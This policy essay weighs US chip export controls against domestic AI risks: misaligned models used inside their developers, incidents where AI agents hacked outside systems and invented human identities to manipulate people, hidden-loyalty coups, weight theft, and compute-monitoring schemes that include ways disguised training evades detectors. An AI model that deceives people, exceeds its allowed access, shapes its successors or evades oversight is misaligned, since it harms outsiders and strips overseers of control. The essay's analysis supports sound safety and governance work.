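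The weakest premise is that someone will use the lead to improve safety, since the export rules don't require it. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, democracies use their "breathing room" to set rules and norms while the American lead keeps growing. But if developers used much of that lead to proceed more cautiously, it would shrink, or at least grow more slowly.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, responded to this problem by calling on the industry to slow down. He was alarmed by AI's growing ability to build better AI and by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. His plan would put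 independent evaluators inside each company, set common limits for developers in democracies, and seek agreement with authoritarian governments where possible. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later outlined legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI systems, alongside "holding the line on export controls". His version of the lead-time argument therefore includes regulation of domestic developers.

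Others value the lead for different reasons. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule because it would help to protect "America's lead in the AI race". To someone who sees the lead as the goal, slowing down gives away what the controls are supposed to protect. Elliot Leavy (2026) objected to Amodei's plan on similar grounds in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Both camps can support export controls, but they will split as soon as someone proposes using the lead to slow down.

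Competition between American companies is a further difficulty. A one-year lead over DeepSeek gives Anthropic little room to slow down if OpenAI is a month behind. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and controls on China do nothing to slow that race. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow, and was preparing to go public. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. Unless a law or an enforceable agreement binds all the leading American companies, the first to slow down may lose business to the others, however far behind China is.

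### How the controls might backfire

A long-standing objection to export controls is that a country cut off from a technology will learn to make it. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dispute that goes back to the Cold War. Hawks want to keep American technology away from rivals. Doves reply that strict controls encourage competing technologies that may surpass America's, and would prefer to make American products the world standard. For example, a Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei, giving Huawei more money and more experienced users to help improve its chips. Heim and Egan expected a blanket ban on renting compute to have a similar effect in China.

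Anthropic replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, since it launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund years before the controls. In *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, Anthropic argued that selling American chips to China would not divert the CCP from that aim. China has also made slow progress in chipmaking. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, would equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese manufacturers have no access to the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said the race would be much tighter if China had the chips as well as the talent and energy.

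These replies are stronger evidence that China is behind than that controls have not helped it catch up. The early state programmes show what Beijing wanted, but the controls affected private Chinese buyers, many of whom would have preferred Nvidia's products. However, Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts at self-sufficiency. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment also make it harder for Chinese factories to meet the demand that chip controls create.

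Much then depends on when the most powerful systems arrive. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that forecast is right, a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 would come too late to affect who develops it first. If transformative AI arrives later, the controls may have removed the United States' main hold over Chinese developers, because a country that makes its own advanced chips has little reason to fear losing American ones. The jurisdiction argument would then no longer support chip controls on China.

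Other critics worry about customers outside China. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest technology ecosystem will win. Its example is Nvidia, whose CUDA software has made developers reluctant to use other companies' chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, similarly defended allowing H200 sales to China by saying they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

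BIS has tried to allow wide sales while keeping controls tight, with uneven results. In July 2026 it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence. American companies can be exempt from the November licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, so it falls mostly on local and other foreign companies, which are presumably the customers most likely to consider a Chinese supplier.

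Anthropic has a reply to this objection as well. China can export many AI chips only if it has some to spare. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world with older Chinese chips, because companies in China are using American chips bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad. Selling H200s to China could therefore help Huawei win customers in Malaysia. This is plausible as long as China's factories cannot meet demand at home. The argument supports restricting sales to China while selling freely to most other countries, and Anthropic does want Washington to promote American AI abroad.

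The last objection is that controls make the race more dangerous. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described Amodei's September essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while calling for restrictions that would widen the American lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the problem to a change in American thinking, from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to preventing China from misusing it. If Chinese leaders believe Washington means to keep them permanently behind, they have a reason to cut corners on safety.

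Anthropic expects the opposite. It argues that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, which gives it more influence over China. There is some evidence for this, since the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up an AI incident hotline with China while the controls were in force. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down. Under Amodei's plan, the United States would eventually ask Beijing to limit Chinese developers while keeping both its own lead and its chip restrictions.

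## The case that the main danger lies with domestic developers

The leading AI developers are American, and they have their new models before anyone else can use them, so a new danger will probably appear first in an American company, whatever chip controls achieve abroad. The public may not know about it for some time. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model in mid-July 2026 was one it used only internally.

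Four threat models start from this observation. A misaligned model could abuse its access inside the company that built it. A customer could misuse a dangerous capability the company released. A thief could copy the model's weights. A small group in the company or the government could use AI to seize power.

### A misaligned model inside its developer

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on companies' internal use of their own models. One of its main concerns was that a developer would put a misaligned model to work on AI research. The scenario goes roughly like this:

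1. A developer trains a model with goals that it did not intend, and its tests miss the fault.
2. Staff give the model work on the company's own code and experiments, with access to its chips and training systems, before any release.
3. The model comes to do more work than people can check, and uses its access to serve its own goals, for instance by influencing how the company trains the next model.
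4. The next model has the same fault and greater abilities. The cycle repeats until the company can no longer correct its systems or reliably shut them down.

This scenario requires neither a foreign government nor customers, and it is hard to see from outside. Apollo called internally deployed systems the least transparent to the research community. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives one reason, which is that most duties to disclose information begin when a company releases a model. Release also opens a model to public scrutiny, and companies often fix the problems users find. A model used only inside the company doesn't get that scrutiny.

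When Apollo published its report, the scenario was mostly hypothetical. In 2026 several models attacked or deceived people outside the tests and tasks they were working on. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, accidentally produced clearer numbers when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had a live internet connection, as was standard in AISI's tests at the time, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people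 and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, reports that agents in this test invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three in a search of about 141,000 test transcripts and the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Only 9.2 million of those showed signs of internet access, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. In all four cases the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Claude may therefore have treated real targets as simulated ones. That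 explanation seems weaker for AISI's test, where the connection was deliberate.

People interpret these incidents differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A year later, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described swarms of agents at OpenAI that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Moody thinks that calling them "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. He has a point about motive, since the model in AISI's test was looking for data that the testers had asked it to find. But a system that deceives strangers to finish an assignment is misaligned by the definition above, even if it has no hostile motive. None of the incidents shows a model shaping its successor, which is the step that would turn a series of security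 breaches into a catastrophe.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is not shrinking as models improve. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through the software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

The most detailed public argument that this risk is small comes from a developer. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its February report. Anthropic thinks that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little damage, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also thinks its safeguards would probably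 limit the damage if some of these claims were wrong, though it is less confident of this for misalignment that affects everything a model does.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the "low" rating was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

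METR's review was lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and did not test the models for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or make redactions but did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

A low risk rating that depends on limited capability has to be reassessed for every new model. If the reviewers had trusted the alignment training, they could have expected at least some of the reassurance to carry over to a more capable successor. They did not trust it, so their agreement about the July models is only weak evidence about the December models.

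It is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that the model was trained to do well on them. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise they are being tested more often than the company thinks. A high score is therefore weak evidence of safety. It would be more reassuring if incidents became rarer as models became more capable, or if outside reviewers with full access concluded that a model was safe for reasons other than its lack of ability. The risk would look higher if investigators found a model concealing abilities from its developer, or taking harmful actions during ordinary internal work and not only in hacking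 tests.

### How much AI research AI already does

Developers disclose some figures on how much of their work they have handed to models. These figures bear on the stage of the scenario where people can no longer check what the models do. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In an October securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, about 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

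These numbers measure different things. A company whose models write nearly all its code can still have people making every important decision, such as which experiment to run. Anthropic's 26 per cent relies on ratings by its own models. OpenAI's average covers success rates ranging from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. All the figures come from companies that benefit from appearing advanced. But the figures all rose quickly in 2026, and Anthropic's rose from almost nothing to a quarter of the work in six months.

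METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it checked this trend. It reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence for them.

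METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release. It considered the model a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely, with some uncertainty, to be able to fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

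That last judgement is the sceptics' best evidence on capability. A model that still needs people to choose problems and judge results cannot run the cycle described above by itself. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", although he remains very worried about later ones.

Sceptics can also point to commercial incentives. A company that cannot trust its own models will struggle to sell them, and it would be harmed early if one damaged its code or research. There is some evidence that this works. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the 2026 incidents. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face, or when a competitor is a month behind.

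The law gives people some protection too. A company whose agents break into someone else's network may have to pay for the damage. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits less well because it punishes intentional access without permission, and an engineer whose agent broke in unexpectedly may not have intended it. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they are of little use when the harm can't be undone.

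### A dangerous capability that reaches the public

A more familiar danger is that someone, such as a criminal, a terrorist or a disgruntled employee, uses a model to do deliberate harm. That person could live anywhere, including the United States. When developers improve a model's general abilities, it may also gain a dangerous skill, perhaps one they didn't intend. The company might then release the model with safeguards that fail, or a competitor might reproduce the skill and release a model without safeguards. People who could never have attacked a power grid or made a biological weapon would then have expert help.

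*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists this among the events that would be almost impossible to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause such harm itself, help develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. He argues that governments should prevent companies from training such models, since containing them afterwards is much harder.

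The best recent measurements concern hacking. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has a model try to break into them without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

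AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, over five months. Zero Energy has stronger security and, unlike the earlier range, no deliberate weakness for the model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

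OpenAI classes both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the classification.

The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The result therefore concerns what the model can do for someone with unrestricted access. At the time of the test, that meant OpenAI and the testers it trusted, since AISI used a pre-release version in mid-November. Ordinary customers get a model that should refuse to help with such an attack.

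Other tests suggest that the models' ability to carry out attacks is still limited. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite".

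### The weaknesses in cryptography

Four days after AISI published its results, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch to one product cannot remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

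Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about the encryption flaws their models found, and consulted it about what to disclose. Officials do not seem to have settled on how serious the problem is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) contrasts two announcements of 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The statements are compatible if the danger is serious but not immediate, though neither gives enough detail to tell.

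The capability had developed quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in production. By early December the companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use.

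This episode is good evidence that dangerous capabilities appear first inside American companies, before release and without the public knowing, but weaker evidence that catastrophe follows. Two companies found the weaknesses, reported them, restricted access and gave others time to change their systems. A hostile government that found them first would probably have kept quiet, and supporters of export controls can cite that as a reason to keep the American lead. The companies also warned that American labs "are not the only research labs".

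How long such a lead lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2025 that these trailed the most advanced models by six to ten months on its cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautioned that the finding might not hold for the more recent jumps in capability, starting with Mythos Preview. If open-weight models could complete Zero Energy within a few months, safeguards on American products would matter much less. The threat would also look greater if investigators traced serious attacks to models already on sale, and smaller if the Astra models failed against a range with active defenders or the public versions consistently refused to take part.

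More capable AI also helps defenders. An August 2026 letter on cyber defence, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer, predicted more numerous and complicated AI attacks in the coming months, but its signatories also thought AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Developers have a commercial reason to be careful, because a disaster traced to their product would bring lawsuits and new regulation. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Federal law already makes hacking and the development of biological weapons serious crimes, which deters most people but does little to stop someone who expects to die or to remain out of reach. One such person may be enough if the model supplies the expertise.

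### Theft of a model's weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can skip training and needs far fewer chips. Barnett estimates that a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but run on only a few. Weights are ordinary computer files, and those of the best open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

In this scenario, a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee steals a copy of the developer's model. The developer's customer checks and the model's refusals no longer protect anyone, because the thief controls the copy and can modify it. The thief can use it for cyberattacks or weapons research, or pass it on. Barnett stresses that once a model exists, nobody can reliably prove to other countries that every copy has been deleted. He is especially concerned about models that can do AI research, since a government with a stolen copy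 could make rapid progress just by running it.

In the most worrying version of model theft, the thief is foreign, but the weakness is in an American company's security. This is why Amodei supports chip controls and also calls for domestic security standards. Running a stolen model takes few chips, so chip controls offer little protection once the weights are stolen.

The Zero Energy results raise the estimate of this threat for two reasons. A model that can break into a hardened network without help is more valuable to steal, and such models make every company's network harder to defend, including those of AI developers. A confirmed theft from a leading developer would raise the estimate much further, as would a foreign model that suddenly matched an American model nobody outside its developer had used. If independent security teams with the resources of a major intelligence service tried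 and failed to break into the developers, the estimate should fall.

American companies' recent complaints about copying are mostly about distillation, which is less serious than the theft of model weights. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are cooperating against it. Despite the word "theft" in the title, a competitor that trains on another model's answers never gets that model's weights. Distillation does show that Chinese developers want the capabilities of American models, but it may also make stealing the weights less necessary.

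A stolen model could soon be out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year, so a rival that waits could soon train something similar. This weakens the case for stealing an average model. It has much less effect on the case for stealing a model that can break widely used cryptography, because a few months of use could be enough to make the theft worthwhile.

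Developers have a stronger commercial incentive to prevent theft of their model weights than to prevent misalignment or misuse, because the weights are among their most valuable assets. But a developer considers its own loss and not the damage a thief could do to everyone else, so it will probably spend less on security than the public would want. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 lets prosecutors charge an employee who steals trade secrets for a foreign government, but it does little to deter an intelligence officer in another country.

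### A small group that seizes power

In the last scenario, the people who control the AI use it to seize power, so no accident or theft is needed. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this scenario for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought thinks the most likely leaders of such a coup are heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It considers the danger real even in established democracies.

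Coups, like repression, have needed many people, and they can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to help. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into a system that passes its security tests and serves its buyer until the coup. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves and use them to gain influence until they were strong enough to seize power.

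Wiblin (2025), in an interview with Davidson, distinguishes three ways someone could seize power: conspirators could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power without any visible moment of takeover.

Suppose the head of an AI company has a few engineers train a hidden loyalty into its models. The armed forces buy the models for drones and planning because they are the best available. The models work as advertised for years, then one day follow the company's instructions instead. Officers who would have refused those instructions can't intervene because AI has replaced their soldiers. Nationality-based compute controls would not prevent this, because no chips cross a border and no foreigners take part.

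Reducing the risk of misalignment can make this threat worse. The better a developer becomes at making models do exactly what it wants, the less likely the models are to pursue goals of their own, but the more useful they are to a would-be dictator. The two dangers can also combine. People who stage a coup with AI have to trust it with weapons and decisions, and they cannot easily use other people to check on it. If the models are misaligned, the conspirators will have given them most of the power they need to pursue their own goals.

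There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, but the December statement on cryptography shows what exclusive access could look like. For now, two companies and some US officials know of weaknesses in internet security that almost nobody else can identify. All public evidence suggests that they have acted responsibly, but outsiders largely have to trust them. The estimate should rise if investigators find a hidden loyalty in a working model, or if an army comes to depend on one company's AI for most of its weapons. It should fall if governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers and let outsiders audit them, as Forethought recommends.

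Anthropic's risk report considers the related danger of deliberately engineered misalignment and rates it low. Sceptics can also argue that software alone can't control territory. The most complete version of the scenario requires large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons. Building that many would take time and factories, and people would notice. An elected leader who used AI for surveillance, propaganda and the daily work of government would need far fewer robots or weapons.

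Competition may help too, since several American companies have models of roughly similar ability and none would want a rival to rule them. That protection disappears if one company pulls far ahead, which some people expect automated research to cause.

Existing law forbids nearly everything in the scenario. The Constitution divides power among the branches of government, and statutes punish sedition and restrict the use of the army for domestic policing. But those laws depend on people to carry them out, including soldiers who refuse unlawful orders and officials who obey courts. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that would replace those people.

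## The case for screening by scale instead of nationality

A misaligned model, a dangerous release, a theft of model weights or a coup would each do more damage if the American company involved had more capable models, and training those takes a great deal of compute. A scale-based rule would screen customers by how much compute they use, whatever their nationality. In the best-known version, compute providers would have to check every customer whose use exceeds a threshold.

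### Checks on every large customer

Egan and Heim (2023) worked out such a scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted it partly to support targeted limits on Chinese customers, which they preferred to a blanket ban. But they were also concerned about domestic dangers and did not exempt Americans, whereas the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers.

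The threshold would be a total number of operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours on a customer's bill. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million to train. Few customers would come near that amount, and most who did would far exceed it. The provider would set alerts at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly as algorithms improved.

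Above the threshold, the provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. It would also need the date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. The customer would have to explain in general terms what the compute was for and who else was subletting it.

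Nationality would still matter after that. Providers would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, and most of the suggested warning signs concern foreign ties, such as being on the Entity List or having a board with links to a country of concern. But the signs also include funding of unclear origin and requests for far more compute than the leading models need, either of which could apply to an American company.

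In 2023, Egan and Heim also raised the possibility that an AI agent might try to rent compute for itself, perhaps to run more copies of its model. A provider that dealt only with verified legal entities would be harder to fool, but it would need good checks, since agents in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test invented human identities to deceive people.

They were more tentative about companies that use their own chips. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use above the threshold, but left the details to further research and expected this to require new authority from the president.

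Among the hypothetical users compared earlier, the American lab with 100,000 H100s would reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks, assuming the chips average 34 per cent of their rated speed. The American start-up and the Chinese group's subsidiary, which rent 1,000 each, would need more than nine years. A rule based only on scale would therefore cover the lab, provided it included in-house compute, but miss the subsidiary, which the November rule targets. Anyone worried about both would need both kinds of rule, and Egan and Heim proposed keeping export controls alongside the customer checks.

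Support for the idea has continued since Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call in December for mandatory screening of cloud customers who develop AI (The News International, *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, 2026). Microsoft has backed the idea since 2023, although Smith's latest appeal is part of an effort to curb harmful AI development by America's rivals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a set size that would combine customer checks with a registry of chips and limits built into the hardware.

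Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. The strictest would start regulating training runs at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, while two others would ban them only above 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred thousand times as many. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in about three weeks.

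### What a provider can see

Providers usually promise not to look at their customers' code or data. Drawing on interviews with six commercial providers, Heim and colleagues examined in 2024 whether a provider could keep that promise and still establish who a customer is, what kind of work the chips are doing and how much computing that work has used.

They thought identity checks were feasible because so few customers need this much compute. A provider could vet each one as a bank vets a high-risk client, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on the client's owners.

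Finding out what the chips are doing, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification, is harder. Providers already record power use and network traffic to keep their equipment running. A large training run leaves a pattern in these records because thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data regularly, with little traffic to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cited research in which software trained on more than 3,000 recorded jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy.

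Heim and colleagues warned that a 5 per cent error rate might still be too high, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs, ten of them training runs it had to report, software that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would catch nine or ten of those runs but also flag about fifty of the other 990 jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. The research also used standardised jobs on a few kinds of hardware, which are easier to classify than the mixture a commercial provider sees. They therefore suggested that customers declare what they are running and that providers use the software to check the declarations, with a person following up doubtful cases.

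Later tests have produced better results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using only built-in readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software correctly judged whether a chip was training a model in 98.2 per cent of cases, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. This is possible because training uses about three times as much energy for each piece of text as answering a user does, since the model must also work backwards through its calculations to adjust its weights.

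Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own software with 20 types of disguise, such as mixing a little training into a lot of ordinary use. The software did worst against evaders who had studied how it worked, catching 43 to 87 per cent of their disguises when it had not seen them before. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips. That is encouraging because frontier models are trained on many chips, but the largest machine in the tests had only eight.

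The third task is compute accounting, or estimating how many operations a customer has used. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 120 days. Each chip has a rated speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 120 days is 10,368,000 seconds, so the most the customer could have performed is:

20,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10,368,000 ≈ 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

This is twice the threshold in Executive Order 14110. But if the chips averaged 34 per cent of their rated speed, the total is only about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and at 50 per cent it is just over 10<sup>26</sup>. The provider cannot tell from the bill alone whether the customer is above the threshold. It has to measure how busy the chips were, or estimate this from power use and data traffic.

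A regulator would also have to specify how to rate each chip. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With the same assumptions, Nvidia's 16-bit rating gives about 38,000.

### What happened when banks had to check their customers

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on the customer checks in American banking law, which took a long time to work. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks reported far more, and their customers became more evasive.

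One method of evasion was structuring. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid notice split their money between several accounts or days. Congress later made this a crime.

Banks also found the checks expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The Treasury office that enforces the rules received $229 million in the 2024 federal budget. Egan and Heim expected compute checks to cost far less, because they would apply to a few customers who spend tens of millions of dollars and already negotiate with a sales team. Their argument is convincing for a threshold near the frontier. At 10<sup>22</sup> operations, providers would be checking university laboratories and small start-ups, and the costs would move closer to those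 in banking.

Shell companies can hide their owners from compute providers, as they can from banks. When Egan and Heim wrote, the Treasury was about to require companies registered in the United States to report who controlled them, which would have helped providers check customers' answers. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from that requirement. A provider would now find it harder to verify who owns an obscure Delaware start-up, the kind of domestic customer the checks are meant to identify.

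Some compute providers may already be handing over customer information for commercial reasons. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia wants to know who the customers of smaller cloud companies are, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips to those companies. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, providers can compile such lists without much difficulty, although these lists go to a chip seller with its own interests, not a regulator.

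### Developers that own their data centres

A bank and its customer are separate companies, so the bank has something to lose if it lies for the customer. This safeguard disappears when an AI developer owns the data centre, because the company is then reporting on itself. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties with their compute suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon respectively. In such cases both sides gain from rapid progress and have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports.

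Even a form filled out honestly would reveal little about the largest developers. The government already knows who runs Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It needs to know what these companies are training and how they use their models internally, which customer checks are not designed to find out. The checks are more useful for little-known customers, such as a new company with unexplained money or a thief who needs many chips to build on a stolen model.

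Executive Order 14110 dealt with in-house compute more directly. Owners of any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, with fast connections between its machines, had to report its existence and location. This applied to American companies too. The lab with 100,000 H100s would have fallen just below the threshold, since its chips total about 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision. Officials learned from the reports where the chips were but not what they were used for, and the requirement ended with the order.

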